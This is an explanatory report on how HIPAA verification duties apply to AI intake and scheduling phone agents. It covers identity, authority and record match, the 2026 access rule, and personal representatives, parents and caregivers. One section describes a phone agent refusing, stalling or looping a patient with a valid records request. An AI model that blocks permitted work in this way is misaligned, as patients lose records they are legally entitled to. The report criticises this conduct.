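# Verifying patient and proxy identity when AI agents handle protected health information

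## What does an AI intake or scheduling agent do, and what must it verify?

An AI intake or scheduling agent is software that answers a clinic's or health plan's phone line, works out what the caller wants and carries out the task, such as booking a visit, noting symptoms before an appointment or passing on a request for records. Older phone systems made callers choose from a fixed menu. The newer agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so callers can speak in ordinary sentences, change the subject and ask for several things in one call. Most of these tasks involve someone's medical record, and a voice on the phone is very little proof of identity. Before the agent discloses anything, even the time of an appointment, a person or system must establish who is calling and what that person is allowed to hear.

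### HIPAA and the information it protects

The governing law in the United States is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. People also use the name for the privacy, security and breach rules that the Department of Health and Human Services issued under the act. Congress mainly wanted to make insurance portable and administration cheaper, and it addressed privacy because electronic billing made medical data easier to move. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), the privacy rule prohibits any use or disclosure of protected health information (PHI) that it does not expressly permit or require. Patients have a right of access, which lets them inspect and get copies of their own records. The rule also requires record holders to verify the identity of any requester they do not know.

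HIPAA applies only to certain people and organizations that handle medical information. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the government's online text of the regulation (eCFR), defines a "covered entity" as a health plan, a clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing data from one format to another) or a health care provider that sends health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. A "business associate" is an outside person or company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a covered entity's behalf, including as a subcontractor. A clinic that buys a phone agent may therefore acquire several business associates, including the vendor, the company that hosts the language model and perhaps another that transcribes the speech. The agent itself is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human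 being, corporation or other legal entity. The duties therefore stay with the clinic and its contractors, whatever the software does.

Protected health information (PHI) is information that identifies someone, or reasonably could, and that relates to their past, present or future health, care or payment for care. A name in a phone book is not PHI, but guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on removing identities from medical data explains that the same name becomes PHI when it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic.

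Telling a caller that a patient, Ruth Adler, is due at a cancer clinic on Thursday at two discloses health information, even if the caller hears no diagnosis or test result. It links a named person to future care, and the type of clinic suggests the probable reason. Under the eCFR, health information includes oral information, and disclosure means divulging it "in any manner" outside the organization that holds it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the privacy rule sets generally the same requirements for all PHI except psychotherapy notes, so an oncology visit and a dental cleaning get equal legal protection. A clinic that wants to guard the oncology visit more closely has to set its own stricter rules.

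### One call, step by step

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched Amazon Connect Health in March 2026 and has published enough about its design to show how it handles a call. The trade publication Healthcare Dive gives the typical example of a patient who calls to see a particular doctor about knee pain.

1. Software converts the caller's speech to text. PHI enters here, often before anybody has asked for a name, since people tend to open with the complaint. The voice can itself be an identifier: HHS lists voice prints among the details that a clinic must strip out under the standard checklist for making data anonymous.

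2. A language model reads the text and selects the next step. AWS's *How We Built Healthcare AI You Can Trust* describes a decision tree that limits the model's choices. At each point the agent checks whether the conditions for moving on hold, calls a software tool and composes a reply. PHI has now reached whichever company runs the model.

3. The agent asks for identifying details. In the settings that AWS's *Agent customization* lays out, these come in a fixed order: phone number or medical record number, then date of birth, then ZIP code or the last four digits of the Social Security number. More PHI enters.

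4. The agent looks for a matching patient in the clinic's record system. AWS's *Epic EHR integration* lists the functions it can call in Epic, a widely used brand of electronic health record. They include matching a patient, reading demographic details and retrieving future appointments. PHI leaves the record system and enters the agent. Every lookup runs through one background account with permission for all of these functions. The caller has no login of their own in this arrangement, so the agent's software has to confine the lookup to the right chart.

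5. The agent retrieves the patient's insurance details and checks eligibility. PHI leaves the clinic for the insurer, which HIPAA permits for purposes of payment.

6. The agent searches for open slots, which contain no PHI, and books one, which creates some. The new appointment goes into the patient's chart.

7. Software turns the agent's reply into speech. PHI leaves for whoever is holding the telephone. In the workflow of AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)*, the agent also sends a confirmation, so the same facts go out a second time.

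8. A record of the conversation may remain. The consultancy BCG describes tools that write call summaries, emails and messages to clinicians after a call, and others that review calls for quality. Each of these holds PHI outside the chart.

AWS advertises a "zero-persistence architecture" that fetches record data live and does not store patient information. This vendor claim does not cover what the clinic keeps. The caller's spoken account of the knee did not come from the record system, so a clinic that saves recordings or summaries has a second store of PHI to protect. Some of that material can later serve as an audit trail showing who asked, how the clinic checked them, what it released and on what grounds.

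AWS transfers calls to human staff when there is an emergency, when the caller is frustrated or asks for a person, or after three failed attempts at a task. The staff member receives a summary that includes the caller's verification status, so the caller doesn't have to repeat everything. However, a mistake in step 3 can go unnoticed after the transfer, because a staff member who sees "verified" on the screen has little reason to ask again.

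Collecting information and giving it out carry different risks. An agent can record symptoms from anyone without revealing anything, but it could add a false entry to the chart, such as an allergy the patient does not have. Reading out an appointment discloses information about the patient, and that cannot be undone. Some answers need no identity check. For example, Salesforce's *Identity Verification*, a guide for developers of call-center software, exempts public facts such as a hospital's location.

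An agent can disclose information while collecting it. For example, asking "Are you still on Elm Street?" gives out an address. AWS's product page describes an agent that reminds patients of upcoming refills even when they called about something else. Someone who passed an identity check to move an appointment may then learn that the patient has a prescription due. Either the opening check has to be strong enough for everything the agent might volunteer, or the agent needs a step-up check, which is a stronger test used only before it discusses something more sensitive.

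### Identity, authority and record match

An agent verifying a caller must establish who is asking (identity), whether that person may have the information (authority), and which patient's chart the request concerns (record match). It can get one of these right and still disclose PHI to the wrong person.

Some callers can prove who they are but have no authority to receive the patient's information. Suppose Daniel Adler calls the cancer clinic about his wife Ruth's Thursday appointment. He gives his real name, and the agent confirms it with a code sent to the number on file for him. But Ruth left him in March and told the clinic to stop speaking to him, so the agent should tell him nothing.

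An agent can correctly determine that someone is authorized to receive a patient's information but fail to verify that the caller is that person. Ruth's daughter Naomi holds a health care power of attorney that is in force. This makes her Ruth's personal representative, someone the law authorizes to make health care decisions for a patient and whom HIPAA therefore generally treats as the patient. The agent finds the document and correctly concludes that Naomi may hear all of Ruth's health information, but the caller is a cousin who gives Naomi's name and knows Ruth's birthday.

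Record match goes wrong more quietly. Adult twins share a house and a landline. One of them calls, truthfully, about her own appointment and gives her phone number, date of birth and ZIP code. All three details fit both charts. If the agent opens her sister's, an honest caller with every right to her own record hears about a visit that her sister had kept private. (The last four digits of the Social Security number would have separated them.)

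Phone agents are prone to confuse finding a patient's record with identifying the caller, because they use the same facts for both. Date of birth and ZIP code help locate a chart and also serve as a knowledge-based check, which tests identity by what the caller knows. A match locates the record but doesn't establish who is speaking, because the details all describe the patient. A daughter who gives her mother's details will match her mother's chart. Such callers are common. Salesforce lists parents, guardians, authorized representatives and other providers among possible callers, and many more are proxies in a looser sense, dealing with the clinic for a relative with or without legal authority.

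Identity proofing establishes for the first time that a person is who they claim to be. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, describes proofing as the stage at which an applicant supplies evidence of identity to the organization that will issue a login. Authentication comes later and establishes only that this is the same person who went through proofing. For example, a patient goes through proofing when she shows a driver's license to open a portal account, and the portal authenticates her when she signs in the next month with a password and a code.

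The telephone check in step 3 fits neither description well. AWS calls it "patient authentication", but a date of birth is a fact that the clinic holds and other people may know, not a credential that the clinic issued to a person after examining evidence. This matters because, according to AWS's product page, callers who pass the check can request a link by email or text to reset their portal password. Access to an account that was set up using a driver's license can then depend on a date of birth and on whoever reads the messages at that address or number.

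### The clinic's agent and the patient's agent

Patients and caregivers can also ask their own AI agents to call the clinic and find an appointment. Bruce (2026) reported in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, expects such agents to arrive and thinks health systems must choose between blocking them and building their own.

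The clinic's agent and the patient's agent have different legal positions even if they run on the same model. A vendor that supplies the clinic's agent handles PHI on the clinic's behalf and is normally a business associate. A company whose assistant works only for the patient does not act for a HIPAA-covered entity, so HIPAA generally does not apply to the company or protect the PHI it receives. When a patient's agent calls, the clinic must verify both who is behind the software and whether that person told it to call.

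### How widely clinics use these agents in 2026

Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a poll of executives at 120 US health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. It found that 75% of the systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. These applications include tools that never speak to a patient.

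*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a narrower figure from a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials. Of their organizations, 28% had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. This count also includes every kind of agent, and the survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security and benefits from concern about the subject. Of the officials surveyed, 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department, so organizations may not be able to count their own agents accurately.

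In *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, Hughes (2026) reported in December that the institute is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. A pilot had cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Because the line serves a cancer center, confirming that a named person is a patient almost always reveals cancer-related information about them.

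Temple Health in Philadelphia has used Amazon's agent since June to verify patients on thousands of calls a week, according to a Temple executive quoted from an AWS blog in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026). Temple now plans to add prescriptions and password resets. An AWS spokesperson told Kayser that at UC San Diego Health the product saves about one minute on a four-minute call and frees some 630 staff hours a week from patient verification. Those figures are at least plausible, since 630 hours at a minute per call is 37,800 calls a week, or nearly 2 million a year, and Fierce Healthcare's *AWS offers agentic AI solution to tackle scheduling* puts the system's annual patient interactions at 3.2 million. Verification was among the first jobs both health systems gave the agent.

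Nobody outside the industry appears to have published a national count of phone agents, and most performance figures come from the companies that sell them. The claim in Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) comes from Sierra, the agent company, and covers bookings rather than completed screenings. The vendor Hyro published the benchmark report that DHInsights (2026) promotes, which draws on input from 387 health care leaders. BCG, which advises health systems on such projects, expects 40% to 50% of calls to still need a person in the near term.

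AWS reports a 92.3% success rate for patient authentication in tests where language models played the patients. It does not say how many of the failures were false accepts, where an impostor gets through, and how many were false rejects, where the agent turns away someone entitled to the information. It also does not say how many of the simulated callers, if any, were impostors.

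## What does HIPAA require before records are released, and when is a check too strict?

HIPAA gives a clinic two duties when someone requests a patient's records. Section 164.514(h) of the federal health regulations (45 CFR) requires the clinic to verify a requester it does not know. Section 164.524 requires it to give patients their own records by a deadline and allows it to refuse only on a short list of grounds. A clinic can therefore violate HIPAA by releasing records to an impostor or by turning away the patient, so stricter checks alone don't ensure compliance.

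Most of the HIPAA privacy rule covers disclosures that clinics are allowed but not required to make, such as sending a chart to a specialist. It requires disclosure only when patients ask for their own records or when HHS needs information to enforce the rule.

### The duty to verify

Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's reprint, includes the text of 164.514(h) and the explanation HHS gave when it first issued the privacy rule in 2000. Under 164.514(h), a covered entity must verify the requester's identity and their authority to have the information before disclosing it, unless it already knows both. If another part of the rule requires a document or statement for the disclosure, the entity must obtain that too, and it may take the document at face value where this is "reasonable under the circumstances".

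The section lists particular kinds of evidence, such as a badge or a letter on agency letterhead, only for public officials, and even there the wording is that a clinic "may rely" on them. In place of formal verification, a clinic can rely on professional judgment when it shares information with relatives and friends involved in a patient's care, and on a good-faith belief when it acts to avert a serious threat.

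The wording of 164.514(h) covers the requester's identity and authority, but not whether the clinic has opened the right patient's record. A clinic that correctly verifies an honest caller and then opens her twin's chart has met 164.514(h), at least on its wording, but has still made a disclosure that the rest of the privacy rule forbids.

People who commented on the draft rule asked HHS to be more specific about how to verify identity, and it mostly refused. One commenter wanted digital certificates, and another proposed photo identification or personal details such as a date of birth. HHS replied that the second proposal was the kind of procedure it had in mind, but that it would be "unwise to prescribe specific means of verification for all situations". When another commenter asked whether knowing a contract number was enough, HHS said it would depend on the circumstances. It approved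 of calling the requester back and noted that many health plans already asked callers for a Social Security or policy number.

HHS requires written policies and procedures "reasonably designed" to verify identity and authority. If a clinic uses a phone agent, someone at the clinic has to decide which facts the agent asks for and write down why those are enough, rather than rely on the vendor's default settings. HHS also told providers to follow "current best practices", so a check that was reasonable in 2000 may not be reasonable now.

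HHS wrote that a clinic may know a requester through a familiar address, phone number or fax number, as well as through personal acquaintance. Trusting any call that appears to come from the number on file is risky, though HHS's wording could be read to allow it. Households share phones, and Daniel Adler may be calling from the landline that his estranged wife Ruth gave the clinic years ago. HHS described with approval a safer procedure, in which staff called the requester back through the main switchboard of the requester's organization, so the clinic chose the number it dialed.

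### Does HIPAA require two identifiers?

HHS explicitly left covered entities to choose how they verify a caller's identity, and Section 164.514(h) doesn't set a number of identifiers. Vendors of phone agents and call-center scripts nonetheless commonly claim that HIPAA requires two, usually a name and a date of birth.

The claim probably comes from hospital accreditation. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has long told staff to use at least two patient identifiers when they give care, so that each patient gets the right drug or blood. This check matches patients to their records. It works because a patient in a hospital bed has no reason to lie about who they are, but a caller might have one.

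Treating two identifiers as a legal requirement can make a clinic too strict or too lax. A single check can be enough, such as when a clerk calls the patient at a number the clinic has used for years and recognizes the voice. Two or more identifiers can also be worthless as proof. Daniel could give Ruth's name, date of birth and ZIP code, which is one more identifier than the supposed rule requires. A clinic can't defend its check by counting identifiers, because the legal test is whether the procedure was reasonable.

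### The right of access

The right of access covers HIPAA's "designated record set", meaning the records that a provider or plan uses to make decisions about people. These include a clinic's medical and billing records and a health plan's enrollment, payment and claims records. Patients can inspect these records, get copies or both for as long as the organization keeps them. The right does not cover psychotherapy notes or material compiled for a lawsuit.

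A clinic currently has 30 days to act on a request for records. It can take one extension of up to 30 more days if it tells the patient in writing why it is late and when it will finish. It may require requests to be in writing if it has told patients about this requirement.

Section 164.524 divides the grounds for refusal into those that are final and those that are open to review. The final grounds cover the excluded material just mentioned, some requests from prisoners, records of an ongoing clinical trial where the participant agreed to wait, information that somebody other than a health care provider gave in confidence, and certain records held under the federal Privacy Act. The reviewable grounds all require a licensed health care professional to judge that access would probably cause serious harm, such as endangering somebody's life or physical safety. The patient can then ask for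 a second professional, who took no part in the first decision, to review the refusal. For either kind of refusal, the clinic must send a written denial in plain language that gives the reason and explains how to complain.

An AI agent can't refuse a request for records on the grounds of harm, because HIPAA leaves that decision to licensed health care professionals. HIPAA also doesn't allow refusal because of an unpaid bill or the patient's reason for asking.

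Failing an identity check isn't on the list either, because the right belongs to the patient and an unverified caller hasn't yet shown that they are the patient. But if the caller really is Ruth, she still has a right to her records after failing the check, and the clinic still has to meet its deadline. Read together, the two sections seem to require the clinic to offer her another way to prove who she is.

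### When a check becomes a barrier

HHS took up this problem in guidance on the right of access that it published in 2016. A clinic must verify the requester, but it may not impose unreasonable measures that block or delay access. The guidance gives three examples of going too far:

- making a patient who wants copies mailed home come to the office to ask for them and show identification
- accepting requests only through a web portal, since not everybody can use one
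- accepting requests only by mail, which adds delay

This guidance allows oral or written verification, and the appropriate method depends partly on how the request arrives. A portal should already have login controls. For a paper request, the clinic's form can ask for enough information to confirm that the requester is the patient.

All three examples concern the channel the patient has to use. None covers a caller who uses the right channel but fails the identity check, which is the usual problem with a phone agent. The guidance doesn't set an acceptable rate of false rejects or a number of questions beyond which a check is unreasonable. A clinic has to argue from the examples. The closest is portal-only access, because a check that a large group of entitled people predictably cannot pass looks much like a channel they cannot use.

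### The final rule of November 2026

HHS published a rewrite of the privacy rule on November 19, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848). The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, confirmed the publication and the effective date in *Department of Health and Human Services* (B-338944). That report reviews whether HHS followed the required procedure for a major rule, not the rule's merits.

The rule grew out of a proposal that HHS published on January 21, 2021, according to HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*. The shorter deadline may have surprised clinics that followed the process closely. In July, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the government's regulatory agenda listed the time limit for access as a separate proposal, which HHS expected to issue in November. A clinic that read this would have expected another round of comments before the deadline changed,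 but the final rule shortened it without one.

| | Until the compliance date | From the compliance date |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days | As soon as practicable, and within 15 calendar days |
| Extension | One, of up to 30 days | One, of up to 30 days |
| Longest lawful wait | 60 days | 45 days |
| Identity checks | HHS guidance warns against unreasonable measures | The rule itself bars unreasonable measures |
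| Portal-only requests | HHS guidance treats them as a barrier | The rule itself bars them |

*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) gives the same deadline and extension. According to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, the 15 days apply even to paper records in an off-site archive, and a clinic that wants the extension must send its written explanation within those 15 days. *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule*, HIPAA Path's guide for compliance officers, adds that the deadline does not pause while the clinic asks the patient to clarify a request.

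Gayed writes that the rule bars an identity check that impedes access whenever a less burdensome one is practicable, but according to HIPAA Path, clinics may choose checks suited to their own circumstances and need not always pick the least burdensome. Both may be describing parts of the same provision. The 2021 proposal defined a measure as unreasonable if it required unnecessary effort from the patient when a less burdensome one was practicable for that particular clinic, and what was practicable depended partly on the clinic's security obligations and technical abilities. If HHS kept that approach, an easier check that the clinic considers unsafe would not count as a practicable alternative. Neither Gayed nor HIPAA Path is an official source, so a clinic should consult the published text before relying on HIPAA Path's looser reading.

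Some checks look hard to defend on either account. HIPAA Path names notarized forms and mandatory office visits as practices that need revision. Gayed gives the example of having to fax a utility bill.

HIPAA Path lists several 2021 proposals that HHS dropped. One would have given patients a broader right to photograph their records during a visit. Others would have required clinics to prioritize urgent requests, prepare individual fee estimates and forward requests to other providers. Clinics may still choose to forward a request. HHS also kept the extension at 30 days instead of cutting it to 15 as proposed. The remaining proposals would have made clinics accept oral instructions to send copies to third parties and capped the fees for those copies.

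HHS estimates, as Gayed reports, that the rule will cost about $784 million in its first year and save about $798 million a year. HIPAA Path attributes those savings to ending the requirement that providers try to get each patient's signature on a privacy notice. But the work of answering access requests will increase, so clinics will have more reason to hand it to software and half as much time to correct the software's mistakes.

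### When the new rule starts to bind

The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO, and clinics must comply by July 19, 2027, according to Gayed. HIPAA Path's *15-Day HIPAA Access Deadline* lists January 18 and July 17 instead. A holiday and a weekend probably explain the difference. Pennic reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication and that compliance is due 180 days after that. Sixty days from November 19 is January 18, which is Martin Luther King Jr. Day in 2027, so the effective date would move to January 19. A further 180 days ends on Sunday, July 18, so the compliance date would move to Monday, July 19. A clinic that complies by July 17 will meet either deadline.

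Until the compliance date, the 30-day limit and its 30-day extension still apply, and so does the 2016 guidance on unreasonable barriers. A clinic that accepts requests only through its portal therefore already conflicts with that guidance. *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices’ records access requirements* (2026), a notice that Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform reposted from the American Dental Association, points out that state law can also be stricter. California, for example, already gives providers 15 days to supply copies. A clinic has to meet its state's deadline when that is shorter than the federal one.

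### Proofing, matching and authorization

The College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), an association of hospital technology chiefs, objected to how the proposal treated verification. According to HIPAA Path, CHIME and a coalition of other health organizations argued that identity proofing, patient matching and confirming authorization are separate functions. These correspond closely to the three questions of identity, record match and authority. The worry is that a rule against burdensome "verification" treats the three functions as one requirement, and that a clinic under pressure to ease that requirement will drop a check that served a separate purpose.

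Suppose an app asks a clinic to send it records, and the app's user has logged in with a well-proofed identity as Ruth Adler, born on a certain day. Even if the proofing is excellent, the clinic still has to find the right Ruth Adler in its records and know that she chose to send her oncology notes to this particular app, because a strong login proves neither.

HHS responded by letting clinics choose measures that fit their setting and contact the patient if they doubt a designated recipient's authority. HIPAA Path notes, however, that the rule does not specifically confirm that a clinic may contact a patient to ask whether they really requested a transfer to a given app. Nothing in HIPAA Path's account suggests that HHS forbade such a call, and a quick one would be hard to describe as an unreasonable barrier. But a clinic that made every app user wait a week for a call would risk creating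 such a barrier.

CHIME's point about separate functions is right, but it doesn't settle how strict each check should be. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari, speaking at the HLTH conference, welcomed the final rule and pressed for simpler identity verification. Valdes founded b.well, which makes software that gathers patients' records, so she has a commercial interest in easy transfers. Hospitals also have an interest in how strict the checks are, because they handle the complaints and breach reports when a transfer goes wrong.

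### Sending records to an app or another person

Under the new rule, a patient can have electronic records sent to a personal health application, which Pennic describes as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. HIPAA Path says this right applies where the clinic's systems can produce the records in the form or format requested. Access through a portal or such an app is free to the patient, according to Gayed.

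Such an app, like a patient's own AI assistant, generally falls outside HIPAA, according to *HHS Proposes Significant Changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, a note by the law firm Katten on the 2021 version of the definition. The clinic therefore has no HIPAA contract with the app company under which it could demand records back, which makes a mistaken transfer hard to correct.

Patients can also direct a clinic to send records to another person, such as a lawyer, a relative or a second doctor. The clinic must comply, because the patient is exercising the right of access. The more familiar authorization form only permits the clinic to disclose records, so the clinic can decline.

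In 2009 Congress gave patients the right to have an electronic copy of their electronic health record sent to someone they choose. In 2013 an HHS rule extended that right to records of every kind, including paper. In the 2016 guidance, HHS said the low fees clinics may charge patients also applied to copies that patients sent to third parties. Law firms and insurers request many records, so the lower fees reduced the income of companies that copy them.

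One of those companies, Ciox Health, sued, and in January 2020 a federal district court in Washington ruled for it on both points in *Ciox Health v. Azar*. HHS could not extend the right beyond electronic copies of electronic health records, because Congress had granted it only for those copies. HHS also could not impose the fee limit on third-party copies through guidance, because that change required public notice and a chance to comment. The ruling did not change patients' right to get their own copies at the limited fee.

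The 2026 rule stays within those limits. According to HIPAA Path, patients can direct copies to another person only from an electronic health record, and HHS left out the fee caps it had proposed for third-party copies. A directive must be "clear, conspicuous, and specific", and the clinic may require it in writing, with email allowed. An AI agent that hears "send everything to my lawyer" can therefore ask for a written instruction before releasing any records. This is not an unreasonable barrier, but the agent should send the caller the form or the address to write to, since a caller who hears only "I can't do that" may reasonably take it as a refusal.

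### Penalties for denied or delayed access

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) within HHS interprets and enforces the privacy rule, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019, OCR began a campaign to enforce the right of access, which has produced more than 50 settlements and penalties. The legal news service Mondaq still listed access as a top enforcement priority for 2026.

The first case concerned Bayfront Health St. Petersburg, a Florida hospital. A mother asked for fetal heart monitor records from her pregnancy and received them more than nine months later. Bayfront paid $85,000 in September 2019 to settle.

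In 2024 OCR fined Essex Residential Care, a New Jersey nursing home, $100,000 for failing to give a son timely access to his mother's records, although he was her personal representative.

OCR imposed a $200,000 penalty on Oregon Health & Science University in March 2025. A patient had asked for her records through a personal representative, and the university supplied some of them in 2019 but the rest only in August 2021. OCR had closed a first complaint by reminding the university of its obligations, and it imposed the penalty after a second.

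All three cases involved somebody asking on another person's behalf, or a parent asking about a pregnancy. Three cases out of more than 50 can't establish a pattern, but they show that being cautious with proxies doesn't protect a clinic from liability. OCR punished the delay in each case. It did not rule that a particular identity check was too strict, and none of the cases involved an AI agent, so nobody yet knows how OCR would handle a case in which software wrongly rejected a patient.

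The sums are small for a hospital system but matter more to a small practice. A settlement also usually includes a corrective plan that requires the clinic to rewrite its procedures and report to the government.

### What an agent may not do to a caller with a valid request

A request made to an agent that answers the clinic's phone counts as a request to the clinic. If the clinic requires written requests and has told patients so, the agent can explain the requirement and send the form. Otherwise, the time limit for responding starts with the call. Section 164.524 has no exception for requests that software misheard, misfiled or dropped.

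Suppose Ruth Adler calls on Monday, August 2, 2027, and asks for the report of her latest scan. The clinic has until August 17 to provide it, or until September 16 if it sends her a written explanation by August 17. She has moved since her last visit, so the ZIP code she gives doesn't match the one on file.

**Refusal.** The agent tells her that it cannot verify her and ends the call. The request is still open, because a lawful denial requires a listed ground and a written notice, but the clinic has stopped working on it. If no employee learns of the call, the August 17 deadline will pass unnoticed.

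An agent can stall by asking which scan the requester means, then which date, then which department, and then promising that someone will be in touch. Those questions may be fair, but they don't pause the deadline under the new rule, and "as soon as practicable" means a clinic can't routinely hold simple requests until day 15.

The patient gets stuck in a loop. The agent sends her to the portal, but she has forgotten her password and has to call the clinic to reset it. The same agent answers and asks for her ZIP code again. She can't get her records, even though no one has refused her request. In practice, this clinic accepts requests only from people who can already use the portal or whose details are up to date, which comes close to the portal-only policy that HIPAA forbids.

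Transferring the caller to staff after repeated failures, as the AWS agent already does, is a partial remedy. For a records request, the transfer has to include the date and content of the request and the caller's verification status. It also has to work outside office hours, when there may be nobody to take the call.

None of this requires the agent to release the scan report just because the caller sounds plausible. The clinic has 15 days, and a callback to the number already on Ruth's chart takes a few minutes. The agent can decline to read out the report, record the request, tell her that a person will call that number tomorrow, and enter the August 17 date in a work queue that staff check.

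## Who may act for a patient, and how do caregivers get access in practice?

Under HIPAA, a person can get someone else's health information as the patient's personal representative, the parent of a minor patient, a relative or friend involved in the patient's care, or someone named on a form the patient signed. Each role requires different proof, and only some oblige the clinic to disclose anything. Many caregivers instead log in with the patient's password.

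| Route | What the clinic needs | Must it disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal representative (holder of a health care power of attorney, guardian, executor) | Proof of identity and of legal authority | Yes, within the scope of that authority |
| Parent of a minor | Proof of identity and of parental authority | Yes, except for certain confidential care |
| Relative or friend involved in care | The patient's agreement or a professional's judgment, but no proof of identity | No |
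| Signed authorization | A valid form and proof that the caller is the person it names | No |

### Personal representatives

Section 164.502(g) requires a clinic to treat a personal representative as the patient, but it doesn't make anyone a representative. According to the eCFR, that authority must come from "applicable law", which usually means state law. HHS's examples of representatives are a court-appointed guardian and someone who holds either a health care power of attorney or a general power of attorney that includes health care decisions. A power of attorney that covers only bank accounts doesn't give its holder this authority.

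A representative's access extends only as far as their authority. HHS gives the example of a power of attorney limited to decisions about artificial life support, whose holder can see only the information relevant to those decisions. An agent that records only whether someone has power of attorney would disclose too much to this person.

HIPAA's general duty to verify applies to representatives, but HIPAA does not name a document that proves authority. The clinic needs evidence that the caller is Naomi Adler and separate evidence that she may act for Ruth. To confirm her authority, it would normally want a copy of the power of attorney, the guardianship order or the court papers appointing an executor, and someone has to read them. HHS describes a sensible process in which the clinic verifies the representative once and then issues that person their own login. After that, an agent can authenticate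 Naomi through her login and look up what information she may receive, instead of asking for her mother's date of birth.

Executors are a special case because they need authority over the estate, not over health care. After a death, a clinic may also share information with relatives who aren't executors if they were involved in the patient's care or in paying for it. The information must be relevant to that involvement, and the clinic may not share it if it knows that the patient wanted otherwise. For example, a hospital may answer a widow's question about her husband's last bill without waiting for a court to appoint her executor.

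### When a clinic suspects abuse

A clinic can refuse to treat someone as a personal representative, even if state law says it must accept them. It needs a reasonable belief that the person has abused or neglected the patient or may do so, or that accepting them could endanger the patient. It must also decide, using professional judgment, that accepting them is not in the patient's best interest. (The online text adds that providing reproductive care cannot be the basis for such a belief, but a federal court vacated the rule containing that sentence in June 2025.)

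Clinicians usually make this judgment in person. In *An Untapped Potential in Primary Care*, an interview study, physicians described talking to the patient and the caregiver separately, examining the patient and reading body language, but they doubted they could do the same through a portal. An agent on the phone has less information than a physician in the room, often just one voice. It can enforce a decision a clinician has already recorded and pass on warning signs, such as someone in the background telling the patient what to say, but a person has to make the decision.

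### Parents and minors

A parent is normally the personal representative of a child who is under age and not legally independent. Section 164.502(g) makes three exceptions, each for a particular health care service:

- the minor consents to the service, the law requires no other consent, and the minor has not asked the clinic to treat the parent as representative
- the law lets the minor have the service without a parent's consent, and the minor, a court or another authorized person consents
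- the parent agrees that the minor and the provider may keep the matter confidential

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Parental Access to Medical Records* points out that a parent can lose personal representative status for one service and keep it for most others. A clinic that closes a teenager's whole record to a parent to protect one visit restricts too much.

If state law expressly permits or requires a clinic to show a parent a minor's information, the clinic may do so even where an exception applies. If state law forbids it, the clinic may not. Where an exception applies and state law doesn't address the question, the clinic may choose whether to show the information, but a licensed health care professional must make that decision. A health system with clinics in several states therefore can't give its agent a single rule for all fifteen-year-old patients.

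In December 2025, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) sent health care organizations a letter, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025), because it had learned that some parents were not getting the access that HIPAA gives them. In one example, a 16-year-old consents to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection in a state that allows this. Depending on state law, the clinic might be able to withhold records of that treatment from the parent, but not the rest of the record. In another example, state law requires parental consent for all care under 15, so a clinic can't make a parent get a 13-year-old's permission before seeing the child's records.

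The letter also says that if a portal's default settings wrongly block parents, the clinic must change them or have its vendor do so. OCR called parental access an enforcement priority and mentioned civil penalties. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS’s Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* notes that the letter did not change state or federal law but shows how OCR intends to enforce the existing rules. BakerHostetler's *Minor Records, Major Problems*, a law firm overview, adds that state laws on parental access are changing quickly.

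At the St. Louis clinics described in *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals*, caregivers lose their access automatically when a child turns 12. HIPAA Journal reports a dispute over similar limits at Fairview Health Services in Minnesota. OCR confirmed to Fairview that HIPAA permits parents to see their children's records, but six weeks later Fairview had not restored the parents' access, and they had to complain again. A phone agent instructed never to discuss a teenager with a parent would also block parents whom HIPAA permits to see the records.

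### Relatives and friends involved in care

Section 164.510(b) usually covers caregivers who have no legal papers. It lets a clinic share information with a relative, a close friend or anyone else the patient identifies, if the information is directly relevant to that person's part in the patient's care or in paying for it.

If the patient can make decisions and is present or can be reached beforehand, the clinic can ask for their agreement to tell the caregiver, give them a chance to object, or reasonably infer from the circumstances that they don't object. If the patient is absent or incapacitated, the clinic must use professional judgment to decide whether telling the caregiver is in the patient's best interests.

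Relatives who call do not have to prove who they are. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out a duty to verify identity and authority but exempts disclosures under section 164.510, where providers use professional judgment instead. HHS tells patients the same thing in *If my family or friends call my health care provider to ask* (2008), and adds that providers may set stricter rules. If the caller is neither family nor a friend, the clinic must also be reasonably sure that the patient asked for the caller's help.

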